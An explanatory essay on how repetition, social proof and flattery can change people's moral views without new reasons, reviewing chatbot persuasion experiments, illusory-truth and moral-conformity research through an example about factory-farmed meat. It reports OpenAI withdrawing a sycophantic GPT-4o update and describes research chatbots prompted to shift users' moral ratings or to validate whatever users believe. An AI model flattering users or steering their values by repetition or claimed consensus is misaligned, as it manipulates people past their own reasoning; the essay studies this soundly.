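# Repetition, social proof and flattery as non-rational routes to AI-driven value change

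## What does it mean to change a moral view without a new reason?

People often change their minds about right and wrong because someone has given them an argument, but their moral views can also change in other ways. A claim can start to sound right because they have heard it many times, a practice can start to seem wrong because most of their neighbours have dropped it, and an opinion can seem more convincing because it comes from a friend who has just complimented them. Psychologists have long studied these effects using printed statements, advertisements and other people as the source. Chatbots are a newer source. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone and note that people increasingly turn to chatbots for personal advice. Whether chatbots shift moral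 views through repetition, apparent consensus or flattery is partly a question for experiment, but it also depends on what counts as a reason.

### A question about meat

Suppose Anna eats meat, feels slightly uneasy about it, and asks a chatbot whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a statistical system that developers train on an enormous quantity of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text is likely to continue. That alone does not make the model good at answering Anna, so the developers train it further. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison quotes OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as saying that it takes the pre-trained model and tunes it on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans.

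According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also trains its models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the models tend to produce the kinds of replies people like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it was too agreeable. The company later said that an extra training signal based on these ratings was among the changes that may have contributed to the model's sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with, validate or praise its user beyond what the case warrants. Whoever runs a chatbot can steer it further with a system prompt, a set of written instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

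An AI could answer Anna's question in four ways, and each could change her view. It could give her the fact that on many pig farms a pregnant sow spends weeks in a crate too narrow for her to turn around in. It could say only that eating meat from such farms is wrong, and repeat this over several weeks whenever she asks about recipes or shopping. It could tell her that more and more people are giving it up. Or it could warmly support whatever view she already leans towards, praise her for thinking so carefully and assure her that her instinct is sound. It would be just as warm if she leaned towards defending her Sunday roast.

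Researchers have deliberately built a chatbot of this last kind. The system prompt in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) instructs the model to respond as someone who finds the user's actions reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and to stay polite and empathic. The instruction is the same whatever personal issue the user raises.

### Judgements, attitudes and values

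"Anna's moral view" could mean several things. It could be a judgement about a case, such as that this farmer did wrong to keep this sow in that crate, or a general attitude to factory farming. *Attitudes and Values* (Hanel, Foad and Maio, 2021) describes attitudes as likes and dislikes towards anything a person can evaluate, from a mosquito to capitalism, and adds that only some attitudes come with moral conviction. In its example, which is close to Anna's case, a person can strongly like steak from past experience and still not order it because she now believes that eating animals is wrong.

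A value is broader still. Schwartz (2022), the psychologist behind a widely used list of ten basic human values, holds that values differ from attitudes and norms because they apply across specific actions and situations. People use values as standards for judging actions, policies and people, and rank them by importance. Anna may value both the welfare of others and her family's traditions, one somewhat more than the other. Learning about the crate could change her judgement of the farm without changing either value or how she ranks them.

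Experiments on moral influence mostly measure how participants rate particular cases minutes after reading or hearing something, though their titles can suggest something broader. Teng and colleagues' title refers to "moral values", but their study collected ratings of short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale of immorality. Each of the 53 participants discussed four scenarios with a chatbot prompted to shift their rating and four with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot pushed for leniency if the participant's first rating was above the midpoint of the scale, and for strictness if it was below. Only 26 participants had scenarios of both kinds. Among them, the average rating on scenarios where the chatbot pushed for leniency fell from 7.49 to 7.10 straight after the chat, and was 6.97 about two weeks later. Where it pushed for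 strictness, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and then to 4.67.

The two-week follow-up is a strength of the study. But the design pushes every rating towards the middle, where extreme first answers tend to drift anyway when people are asked again. The control scenarios' stability does not rule out this drift, because their ratings were already near the middle at the start, averaging about 5.4. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that, in their view, exclude it. They also asked how severely each wrongdoer should be punished and found small, inconsistent effects, which they attribute partly to a prompt that targeted only immorality ratings. A changed value would probably affect related judgements too, so the safer reading is that people changed their minds about some particular cases.

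Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, came closer to showing a change in general moral views. In their first study, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version argued from moral rules and the other from consequences. The researchers then used the pattern of each person's answers across all 20 dilemmas to calculate separate scores for how strongly that person inclined to rule-based and outcome-based morality. Each version raised the score for its own principle and barely changed the other. Two weeks later, the groups still differed by about half a standard deviation on the rule-based score and about three quarters on the outcome-based one. However, the scores came from judgements of the same dilemmas that participants had discussed with the chatbot.

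Researchers also measure stated intentions. *Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) comes closest to Anna's subject, with intention to eat less meat as its main outcome, but language models played both the persuader and the people being persuaded. The simulation may help someone design a study, but it is not evidence about how Anna would respond.

### Reasons and causes

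Every change of view has a cause, but the cause need not be a reason. Philosophers have worked out the difference mainly for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, which the person takes to count in favour of it and acts on. If a government taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, its motivating reason is also a normative one. If it instead does so because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, reducing obesity is still a good reason for the tax, but it isn't the reason the government acted on.

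The entry adds explanatory reasons, which explain an action but need not justify it or be what the person acted on. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. She is innocent, so nothing justifies the killing. The fact that he believes she has been unfaithful explains why he kills her.

In Anna's case, the sow's suffering counts in favour of the view that factory farming is wrong. If she has the sow in mind when she changes her view, the suffering is also her own reason for the change. But if she has simply encountered the verdict thirty times, the repetition explains why she holds the view, but she could not cite it to defend the view.

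A change of view is reason-driven, then, if it happens because the person took in a consideration bearing on whether the view is right, and would not have happened if that consideration had been visibly bad. If Anna's view would have shifted just as far had a chatbot told her that factory farming is wrong because pigs have curly tails, then something other than the content of the consideration changed her view. A non-rational route is a way of changing a view that works whether or not anyone has given a new consideration for the new view.

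Repetition can change a moral view without supplying a new reason. It makes a statement easier to process, and people tend to mistake that ease, which psychologists call processing fluency, for a sign of truth. As a result, they tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which is known as the illusory truth effect.

Social proof, or perceived consensus, is a person's impression of how many others share a view, used as a cue that the view is right. The reply about more and more people giving up meat influences that impression without mentioning pigs.

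Flattery is a form of ingratiation, the use of praise, agreement or favours to make someone like or trust the speaker. People who like the speaker are then more likely to agree with the speaker's opinions. Hanel and colleagues report that people agree more with a statement when it is attributed to someone they like than when it is attributed to no one.

"Non-rational" is a weaker word than "irrational". Anna would be irrational if she accepted that the animals suffer terribly and that this made the practice wrong, but still called it harmless. She can change her view by a non-rational route without any such conflict with her reasons, and the resulting belief can be true. For example, a child who learns only through repetition that one must not torment cats has learned something true.

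Not every non-rational influence is manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of dressing up for an interview, which gives the interviewer almost no information about how the candidate usually looks, but which hardly anyone would call manipulation. The entry also opens with ten tactics that people commonly call manipulative, including charm, peer pressure and persistent nagging, which closely resemble flattery, social proof and repetition. The definition leaves open whether a non-rational origin counts against a moral view.

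### Why the line does not run between argument and feeling

People can take in reasons through their emotions as well as through arguments. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, McKenna (2025) gives an example that fits Anna's case well, a film of conditions inside a factory farm with hardly any narration. The film contains no premises or conclusion, but McKenna argues that a viewer who is horrified by it and changes her mind is responding to reasons, and no less rationally than someone who read the same points in an argument.

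*The Persuasive Use of Emotions* (Dow, 2019) draws on Aristotle's advice to public speakers to explain how a feeling could be part of an audience's reasoning. On this account, a skilled orator arouses anger by presenting evidence that someone has done the sort of thing that merits anger. The emotion is an interim conclusion from that evidence, and then serves as a premise for the audience's verdict. Dow's main example is Sojourner Truth's 1851 speech in Akron, Ohio, in support of women's rights. It persuades largely through admiration for women's work, indignation at their treatment and some ridicule of the opposition, and few people would want these removed.

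Some philosophers object that emotions don't themselves justify anything and merely stand in for the genuine reasons underneath them. Vahid (2025), in *The perceptual model*, argues that this objection misses the difference between the reasons there are and the reasons a person possesses. The dispute matters little for Anna's case, because her horror is a response to what happens to the animals whether it is a reason or only stands in for one. It ought to fade if she learned that the footage was fake, whereas cheerfulness after a compliment would have no such connection to how pigs are treated.

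An orderly argument can persuade people who haven't weighed it. McKenna distinguishes the content of a message from how its recipient processes it, so a person may accept a message full of evidence only because it suits her politics. An older psychological theory, the elaboration likelihood model, describes two ways of processing a message. People with the motivation and opportunity to think about an issue assess its merits slowly, while those without them rely on quick rules, such as supporting whatever their party supports. Anna could read three paragraphs on animal welfare and take away only the impression that the answer was long and sounded informed.

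### Reasons and cues in one message

A chatbot is unlikely to produce replies as tidy as the four to Anna. A realistic answer would thank her for a thoughtful question, describe the crate, mention that many people are eating less meat, and end by agreeing with her unease. If she then rated factory farming as worse than she had an hour before, the rating would show that her view had shifted but not which sentence caused the shift.

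Philosophical definitions have the same problem. McKenna adopts an account of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas (2024). On this account, one person rationally persuades another if she brings about the new attitude only by giving reasons, the other person adopts it because he recognises some of those reasons, and the persuader intends all of this. A reply to Mitchell and Douglas, *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful*, describes someone choosing between two diets, each supported by factual and scientific arguments. She cannot tell which case is stronger, so she chooses the one she heard first. She was given reasons and recognised them, but the order of presentation decided her choice. A single change of view can therefore depend both on a good reason and on how that reason happened to be presented.

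The cues can also carry some evidence. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that many nudges, small changes in how a choice is set out, act as implicit recommendations, so an employer who enrols staff in a pension scheme by default is in effect advising them to join. McKenna accepts this for pensions but doubts it for the picture of a fly that some washrooms put in urinals to improve men's aim. The news that people are giving up meat might similarly be a sign that they have learned something. Repetition can also prompt reasoning. McKenna counts earlier encounters with a message among the things that lead people to engage with it, so Anna might finally think about the verdict after hearing it for the tenth time.

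Neither chatbot experiment shows which route changed participants' views. Participants in the Hong Kong study of Teng and colleagues liked the persuasive chatbot no better than the neutral one, which counts somewhat against liking as the explanation, but they could have yielded to its arguments, its insistence or its apparent authority. Lyu and colleagues suggest that their participants had internalised the arguments, because the effect lasted two weeks. The participants may have done so, but they had also met the same moral principle in conversation after conversation, across 20 dilemmas, and a view absorbed through repetition could last two weeks too. To tell these two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to vary the quality of the reasons while keeping the number of repetitions constant.

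## Does repetition make moral claims seem truer and wrongs seem milder?

Research on repetition and belief began with trivia. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to rate how certain they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. The statements, on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, were plausible, but few college students would have known whether they were true. One was that a man in Malaysia who is jailed for drunkenness takes his wife with him. Participants gave ratings in three sessions, two weeks apart, with some statements repeated across sessions and others not. Although they were given no evidence between sessions, participants grew more confident in the repeated statements, true and false alike, while their ratings of the others stayed the same.

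Most later studies last a day or less. Participants read a list of statements, often while doing a task such as sorting them by topic, and then rate the truth of a second list that mixes repeated statements with new ones. The size of the illusory truth effect is the average difference between the ratings of repeated and new statements.

### How strong the effect is

Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies of whether repetition makes statements seem truer. They estimated the effect at about half a standard deviation when comparing repeated statements with new ones, and at 0.39 when comparing ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 after correcting for the tendency of small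 studies to report large effects. The correction matters because an earlier review had found that 96% of studies on the effect reported statistically significant results, a rate so high that some nonsignificant results probably went unpublished.

This average provides little evidence about moral views, because Ye and colleagues counted only ratings of truth and left out studies that asked participants how far they agreed with a statement. The effect was also weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), possibly because readers are more wary of text that looks like a social media post.

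Knowing the right answer does not fully protect people from the effects of repetition. Fazio and colleagues (2015) gave participants falsehoods such as the claim that a sari is the short, pleated skirt that Scots wear. Reading such a claim made it seem truer later, even to people who could give the correct answer when asked. Psychologists still disagree about whether people rely on familiarity despite what they know, or only when they lack the relevant knowledge. But repetition doesn't appear to make claims as absurd as the Earth being a perfect square seem truer, according to *That's just like, your opinion, man* (Riesthuis and Woods, 2023).

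Judging whether each statement is true on first reading helps more. When participants did this, the later effect of repetition averaged 0.10, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. This protection seems to wear off after about two days. Warnings have had more mixed results.

### Why a familiar sentence seems true

The most common explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a sentence they have met before. Ease can make a sentence seem true even without repetition. In an experiment that Riesthuis and Woods describe, people rated statements in a clear typeface as truer than statements in a hard-to-read one. People also seem to learn the link between ease and truth, because researchers have reversed it. Participants who had learned to associate easy reading with falsehood then rated repeated statements as less true than new ones.

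*Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* analyses response times with a diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until there is enough for one answer or the other. Repetition shortened the time people needed to read a statement. It also biased them towards answering "true", and this bias did not depend on how fast the evidence built up. When the analysis included reading time, the evidence for "true" built up faster as well. The bias is the clearest case of a non-rational influence, since it would favour any repeated statement whatever its content.

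The psychologists Unkelbach and Rom's referential theory goes further and explains why a repeated sentence becomes easy to process. Someone who reads that the Pan-American Highway is the longest road in the world probably already connects the highway with roads, but may never have connected it with "longest". Reading the sentence creates that link, and reading it again strengthens it. The parts of the sentence then fit together in memory, and people take the fit as a sign of truth. The theory implies that repetition should work even if the wording changes, as long as the meaning stays the same. The pooled data are consistent with this. Paraphrases produced an effect at least as large as exact repetition, though only 16 of the 366 effect sizes came from paraphrases.

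Repetition can also change what people like. In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc reported that the more often people had seen a nonsense word, an unfamiliar character or a photograph of a face, the more they liked it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. A face is neither true nor false, so the effect cannot depend on mistaking ease of processing for truth, although that ease may still cause the liking.

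These mechanisms would change Anna in slightly different ways. If she kept hearing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, the sentence might start to sound correct, or she might come to associate "factory farming" with "wrong". Mere exposure could make her like the idea of a meatless Sunday lunch more without changing any of her beliefs about pigs. People may well call a moral claim true partly because they like it, so a single rating of how true the sentence seems would not distinguish these changes.

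### Repeated opinions

Few researchers have tested the effect of repeating anything like a moral claim. Only 12 of the effect sizes that Ye and colleagues collected came from opinions and marketing claims. For a long time, the main evidence on opinions was a 1989 experiment by Arkes and colleagues, which included the statement that competition in schools is not good for young children. Riesthuis and Woods count about 55 articles that cite the experiment as showing that repetition makes opinions seem truer. But its key test missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and Arkes and colleagues never analysed the opinions separately.

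Riesthuis and Woods then ran three experiments with 552 people in the United States. In two of them, participants first sorted sentences into facts and opinions by their wording, played Tetris for five minutes, and then rated old and new sentences for truth on a seven-point scale. Repetition did not raise the truth ratings of opinions such as that the refrigerator was the greatest invention of the 1700s, or of political opinions such as that the death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime. Repeated political opinions averaged 4.18 and new ones 4.14.

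In the third experiment, participants sorted the same sentences by topic instead, and repetition had a small effect. Repeated political opinions averaged 4.83 and new ones 4.71, a standardised effect of 0.15. True factual statements gained the same amount. The gain was below the 0.2 points the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest difference that would matter in practice, though their data could not rule out an effect of that size.

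They conclude that recognising an opinion as an opinion can protect people from the effect of repetition. But sorting facts from opinions may instead have led people to use the truth scale to rate how factual a sentence looked, which would leave little room for repetition to change the ratings. People who had done this sorting rated new political opinions as less true than people who had sorted by topic did (4.14 against 4.71), and new factual statements as more true (5.55 against 4.99). The comparison is only suggestive because the participants came from separate experiments.

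The claims about schools and the death penalty are also partly claims about what works, which research could in principle settle. There is even less evidence about purely moral claims, such as "eating factory-farmed meat is wrong". Hearing such a claim repeatedly plausibly makes it seem a little truer, but this is an extrapolation from trivia and a few political statements. The effect might also depend on whether Anna hears the sentence as a statement of fact or as somebody's opinion.

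### Repeated wrongs

The evidence on repeated exposure to descriptions of wrongdoing is much better. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments with 3,301 participants. Effron preregistered six of the experiments, recording his plans before he collected the data. The wrongs ranged from sharing fake news to business misconduct, breaches of basic moral principles and everyday bad behaviour. Participants judged a deed as less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already read the same description of it.

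Repetition made wrongs seem milder, though it could have made them seem worse by making them more prominent in people's minds or giving the impression that they were notorious. Effron attributes the result to fading emotion. People felt less bad about a deed when they had read about it before, and the less bad they felt, the more mildly they judged it. The effect disappeared when he told participants to base their judgements on reason rather than emotion.

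That last result connects with McKenna's point that horror at a factory-farm film can be a response to reasons. If so, a viewer who feels less horror at the fifth showing has not learned anything that makes the farm less bad. She still knows everything she knew the first time and could presumably act on it if asked to think it through.

Laboratory participants read the descriptions a few minutes apart with nothing in between, but most people don't encounter the news that way. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron ran the experiment by text message. For 15 days, they sent 607 adults in the United States five headlines a day about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. To make sure that participants read the headlines, the researchers paid them to reply with a rating of how interesting each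 one was. On day 16, participants rated eight of these headlines and eight new ones on scales from 0 to 100. All 16 were false, though participants learned this only at the end.

Participants rated the repeated wrongdoings 79.40 on average for how unethical they were, and the new ones 80.85. The standardised effect was 0.12, about half of what Effron had found in the laboratory with similar headlines, where ratings fell by 3 points. Only three participants guessed that the study was about repetition and moral judgement, so the others were probably not trying to give the researchers the result they wanted. The delay was often shorter than 15 days, because participants had received many of the headlines the day before the final survey. The experiment therefore shows that the effect can last for a day or more, but not that it lasts for weeks.

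A drop of one and a half points is small, and participants still considered the deeds very wrong. Pillai and colleagues argue that it could matter when millions of people keep reading about the same scandal. That may be true, but an experiment on average ratings can't show whether such a shift would change people's behavior, such as whether they would stop buying from the company.

The researchers also asked how angry each deed made participants and how unusual it seemed. Lower anger accounted for about 0.97 points of the drop, and seeing the deed as less unusual accounted for another 0.25. The role of unusualness had received only mixed support in the earlier experiments. It fits with people's tendency to confuse how often they hear about something with how often it happens, and to treat common behaviour as more acceptable. Both figures come from correlations between participants' ratings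 in the same survey, so they do not establish that anger or unusualness caused the milder judgements.

### What further repetition adds

Participants in the text-message experiment saw each headline 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, counting the final survey. Ratings changed roughly with the logarithm of the number of views. The researchers estimated that each doubling lowered the unethicality rating by about half a point and raised the truth rating by about one point. The second view therefore changed ratings about as much as the last eight of the 16 views combined. This helps explain why Effron's earlier experiment, which compared one, two and six views, found a drop in unethicality ratings between the first and second views but no reliable change after that.

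Repetition raised truth ratings more slowly for the headlines than for trivia. In an earlier text-message study by Fazio, Pillai and Patel (2022), ratings of trivia statements rose almost three times as steeply, relative to the length of the scale.

The small effect of a single repetition does not rule out repetition as an explanation for the result of the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, where hearing one moral principle applied to 20 dilemmas left a gap of half a standard deviation or more between the groups two weeks later. In the third experiment by Riesthuis and Woods, one repetition moved political opinions by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. But if opinions follow the same logarithmic curve described above, 20 encounters would have about four times the effect of two, or roughly half a standard deviation. This calculation is very rough, since a principle applied to 20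 different cases is not the same as one sentence repeated 20 times.

### More believed and less condemned

The text-message participants rated repeated headlines as truer than new ones, at an average of 51.12 out of 100 against 47.33, and the acts they described as less unethical. This combination is odd because people would presumably be more upset to learn that a flight attendant really slapped a crying baby than to read about it in a novel. Since repetition made the reports more believable, it might have been expected to make people judge the acts more harshly.

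Pillai and colleagues found slight evidence of the reverse, that higher truth ratings went with milder judgements. They suggest that people who want to believe in a just world have more need to explain away a real wrong than an invented one. But the path through truth ratings accounted for less than a tenth of a point. The researchers had not planned the analysis, and once they controlled for anger and unusualness, the link between truth and unethicality was not statistically significant. A simpler explanation is that repetition makes the report easier to believe and separately reduces anger.

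Someone trying to change Anna's mind could get very different results from repeating a verdict than from repeating a description. If a chatbot kept telling her that factory farming is wrong, she might find the verdict a little more credible. If it kept describing the sow in the crate in the same words, she might become more certain that farms use such crates but less troubled by them. An animal welfare group that shows its supporters the same film every month could have this problem too. This contrast is a prediction, because none of these experiments compared a repeated verdict with a repeated description. Pillai and colleagues expect that people would also become numb to a wrongdoing if they read about it in different words each time, but they have not tested this.

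### Is ease a fair guide to truth?

The psychologists Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that it can be reasonable to trust a sentence because it feels familiar. If people come across true statements more often than false ones, a statement that feels familiar is more likely to be true than one that doesn't. True statements tend to recur because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so any particular error is repeated less often.

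Suppose a visitor asks ten people in a town when the market opens. Four give the right time, and the other six each give a different wrong one. Most of the answers are wrong, but she hears the right time four times as often as any wrong one. If the time that sounds most familiar is the one she has heard most, she should go with it.

What makes repetition informative here is the ratio between two probabilities, the chance of hearing a claim again if it is true and the chance of hearing it again if it is false. In odds form:

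odds after hearing it again = odds before × (chance of hearing it again if true ÷ chance of hearing it again if false)

In the market example, the ratio for each new answer is 0.4 divided by 0.1, so each hearing of the right time multiplies its odds against a given wrong time by four. If the two chances are equal, the ratio is one and repetition carries no information, even if most circulating claims are true.

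Repeating a claim adds no evidence for it when the speaker would repeat it whether or not it was true. An advertiser will run the same slogan every evening whether or not the toothpaste works. If a chatbot has instructions to call meat-eating wrong whenever Anna asks for a recipe, she learns no more from the thirtieth reply than from the first. The same is true of an acquaintance who keeps bringing up his opinion, but a system that talks to a very large number of people could repeat itself far more often than any acquaintance could.

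People could still use the cue sensibly if they noticed such situations and ignored the familiarity. The laboratory studies suggest that they mostly don't. Experimenters usually choose which statements to repeat without regard to truth, yet participants rate the repeated ones as truer. Ye and colleagues found no sign that the effect depends on whether an experiment's statements are mostly true or mostly false. However, participants in a short experiment have little chance to learn how reliable its statements are, and the experiments that reversed the link between ease and truth show that people can adjust.

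This kind of learning is harder with moral questions. The visitor who trusts a familiar but wrong opening time will find the market closed, whereas someone who trusts a familiar but wrong moral claim may never discover the mistake. Many people may also repeat the same moral error, while mistakes about opening times tend to vary. In societies that kept slaves, people grew up hearing that slavery was natural, and those who profited from it had good reason to keep saying so. Familiarity is still a fair guide for a child whose parents keep telling her not to torment cats, because they chose what to repeat partly by whether it was right.

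Even where the argument works, it justifies only the increase in belief. Hearing about a company's cruelty from many sides may be some evidence that it happened, but it isn't evidence that the animals suffered less. First reactions may often be too angry, so a cooler second judgement might be more accurate for some deeds, but then the cooling would have to depend on the deed. In the text-message experiment, Pillai and colleagues randomly assigned participants to schedules that determined which headlines each person saw again. The same deed seemed worse to people reading about it for the first time than to people who had already received the headline.

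## Do people revise their moral views when told what others do or are coming to think?

Repetition may soften moral judgement partly by making a wrong look common. A speaker can also tell people directly how common it is. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do or believe, and an injunctive norm is what most of them approve or disapprove of. If most of Anna's colleagues order meat at lunch, that is a descriptive norm in her office, and if most would frown on a colleague who lectured the table about pigs, that is an injunctive one. A dynamic norm is news that a behaviour or view is becoming more or less common, such as a chatbot's remark that more and more people are giving up factory-farmed meat.

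### Learning from a group and fitting in with it

Psychologists have two main explanations for why people go along with a group, which Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard set out in 1955. Under informational influence, people treat others' answers as evidence, because others may know better. Under normative influence, they want to fit in, or at least avoid rejection. The difference matters for moral views because someone who takes her colleagues' opinion as evidence may come to believe it, while someone who only wants to get along with them may voice it without changing her mind.

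In experiments in the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines, an easy task, in a group of actors who all gave the same wrong answer. Participants gave the group's wrong answer about a third of the time, and three-quarters of them did so at least once, according to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*. When Asch talked to them afterwards, most said either that they thought they must have misread the lines or that they had not wanted to seem out of step. Only a few seemed unaware that their answers were wrong. According to FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter in an open textbook, a single ally could be enough to weaken the pressure. That fits both explanations, since an ally keeps a dissenter from standing alone and also gives them evidence that they read the lines correctly.

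In 2013, Kundu and Cummins replaced the lines in Asch's conformity experiment with moral dilemmas and found that participants' answers still shifted towards the group's. Lisciandra and colleagues found the same that year when participants spoke their answers aloud among actors, but not when they read the actors' answers on a screen and typed their own. This would make sense if participants mostly wanted to avoid awkwardness.

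Paruzel-Czachura (2024), who describes both experiments, tested a setting between the two. She and two colleagues randomly assigned 120 adults either to answer 12 dilemmas alone or to join a Zoom call with four actors, who posed as participants and always answered first. On eight of the dilemmas, the actors all gave the answer that most people in earlier research had rejected. In one of these, a doctor can save five patients only by killing a healthy young man for his organs. Nobody who answered alone found this appropriate, but 15% did after hearing all four actors say it was.

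Answers shifted towards the group on all eight dilemmas, and the shift was statistically significant on four. It averaged about 13 percentage points where the researchers classed the actors as siding with a moral rule, and about 15 where they classed them as siding with the better overall outcome. Bostyn and Roets (2017), in *An Asymmetric Moral Conformity Effect*, had found that people followed majorities who defended moral rules but not those who favoured the better outcome. The video calls produced no such difference. The researchers had expected more conformity than Asch found, because moral dilemmas are harder and more subjective than judging the length of lines, but the shift of about one person in seven was well short of what they expected.

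Participants gave their answers only aloud, in front of the group. Nobody asked for their views beforehand or in private afterwards, so someone who accepted the transplant on the call may still have believed it was murder. A later project summary published by NCN, Poland's national funder of basic research, lists as an open question whether group pressure can lastingly change moral beliefs.

### Opinions from people who are not there

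No one else watches Anna's conversation with a chatbot, so being told what absent strangers think is closer to her situation. In 2017, psychologists gave 592 Americans one of two stories online. In one, a family eats its dog after it dies. In the other, passengers in a sinking lifeboat sacrifice an injured man. Some participants first read that 58 earlier respondents (65 for the lifeboat) had rated the act morally condemnable. Others read that the same number had rated it acceptable, and a third group read neither. Everyone then rated the act from 0 (completely acceptable) to 10 (completely condemnable).

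People who had read about the condemning strangers gave the family who ate the dog an average rating of 7.09, compared with 5.80 among those who had read about the accepting strangers. For the lifeboat case, the averages were 6.08 and 4.82. People who had not read about any strangers gave average ratings in between, 6.26 for the family and 5.43 for the lifeboat, and did not differ reliably from either of the other groups.

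The sentence about the strangers gave participants almost no information. Both versions were true, because that many people in an earlier experiment had given each kind of rating, but neither version mentioned how many had disagreed. A reader who saw both would have found equal numbers on each side. Yet each version shifted judgements towards the rating it reported, as one would expect of a non-rational route.

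In a second experiment, the psychologists reported a comment from the group along with the head count. Some participants read that 75 people had condemned the lifeboat passengers and expressed outrage at them as barbaric murderers. Others read that the 75 had commented, in more reasoned terms, that the passengers had no right to choose who dies and that taking a life is never okay. The reasoned comments moved ratings towards the reported view by 1.09 points in the dog scenario and 0.86 in the lifeboat scenario. The emotional comments moved them by only 0.27 and 0.08.

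In the first experiment, the count alone moved ratings by about 0.6 points from the middle group on both stories. Adding reasons therefore seems to strengthen the count's effect, and adding an angry quotation may weaken it, though this comparison is rough because the two experiments had different participants. Nobody read the reasons without the count, so it is unclear how much knowing about the 75 people added to the effect of their reasons.

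A wish to fit in is a poor explanation here, since participants were alone at a computer and the strangers would never learn their answers. Research on punishment also suggests that people follow groups who can do nothing for them. Neuroscience News' *Individuals are swayed by their peers, leading to more severe punishments* describes experiments in which a past group's preference for punishing swayed people even though that group could no longer affect the outcome. But in the researchers' model, groups made people less cautious and more impulsive and raised the value they placed on punishing, which does not look much like weighing evidence. People who decided as jurors followed the group less readily than people who decided as victims, and paid more attention to how serious the offence was.

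Information about other people's moral opinions and social reward may both influence moral judgements at the same time. *Social Influence on Moral Judgements*, the abstract of a talk on experiments in economics, reports a separate channel for each.

### What changes when people learn that a behaviour is common

The most detailed evidence on how people infer what others think from what they do comes from *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024), which reports a pilot and five main studies with 2,671 people in all. The scenarios involved everyday behaviour such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a co-worker's lunch or wearing socks with sandals.

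In the main studies, participants first rated each behaviour on 100-point scales. They rated whether most people would approve of it, how moral others would think it, how moral they themselves thought it, and how likely they would be to do it. After ten trivia questions, they reread the scenarios. This time, some were told that 80% of the people in the scene were doing the behaviour (for example, 8 out of 10), and others that 20% were. They then repeated all the ratings.

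The researchers pooled the results for the behaviours people viewed negatively, because ratings of the positive ones started too close to the top of the scale. The table gives the average change in standard deviations.

| What participants rated | After learning that 80% do it | After learning that 20% do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether most people approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral other people think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
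| How moral they themselves think it is | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

People mostly revised their beliefs about other people, which is a sensible response to the information. If eight people in ten talk in the library, it is a fair guess that few of them mind. People's own moral judgements barely changed. Those who disapproved of a behaviour still disapproved of it about as much, on average, after learning that most people did it.

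There may still be a small effect despite the flat average. In each of the five studies, people's own moral judgements changed more favourably among those given the 80% figure than among those given the 20% figure. The gap was 1.4 to 6.2 points, compared with 24 to 30 points for approval. For harmful behaviour and personal preferences, people's own ratings fell the second time in both groups, and fell further after the 20% figure. Participants may have become slightly stricter the second time whichever figure they saw, with the higher figure reducing that shift. This explanation can't be tested with these data because everyone saw a figure before giving a second rating.

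Deutchman and colleagues see a paradox in the results: people think others' moral judgements are easily swayed, even though their own are not. But the participants never said that anyone had been swayed. They may have concluded that the people in the scene had thought the behaviour acceptable all along.

The gap between the two groups' own moral judgements was widest for conventions such as keeping quiet in a library, narrower for fairness and narrowest for harm. This partly supports the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm only if they think others follow it and expect them to, but keep to a moral norm regardless. Factory farming is largely a question about harm, so Anna's view of it might be harder to change than her view on tipping a hairdresser. But if she also thinks of the Sunday roast as a custom, what her neighbours eat could influence her more.

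### Is common behaviour judged more moral?

Earlier research found a clearer effect on people's own judgements. According to Deutchman and colleagues, Lindström and colleagues proposed in a 2018 paper that people use a "common is moral" heuristic, judging how moral a behaviour is by how often it occurs. Lindström's team found that people rated both selfish and helpful behaviour as more moral when it was common than when it was rare.

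The Aquila Report, a religious news site, describes an experiment in which players received money that they could keep or invest for the benefit of everyone in the game. Observers judged the players' choices and recommended penalties for the selfish ones. They proposed milder penalties when most players were selfish.

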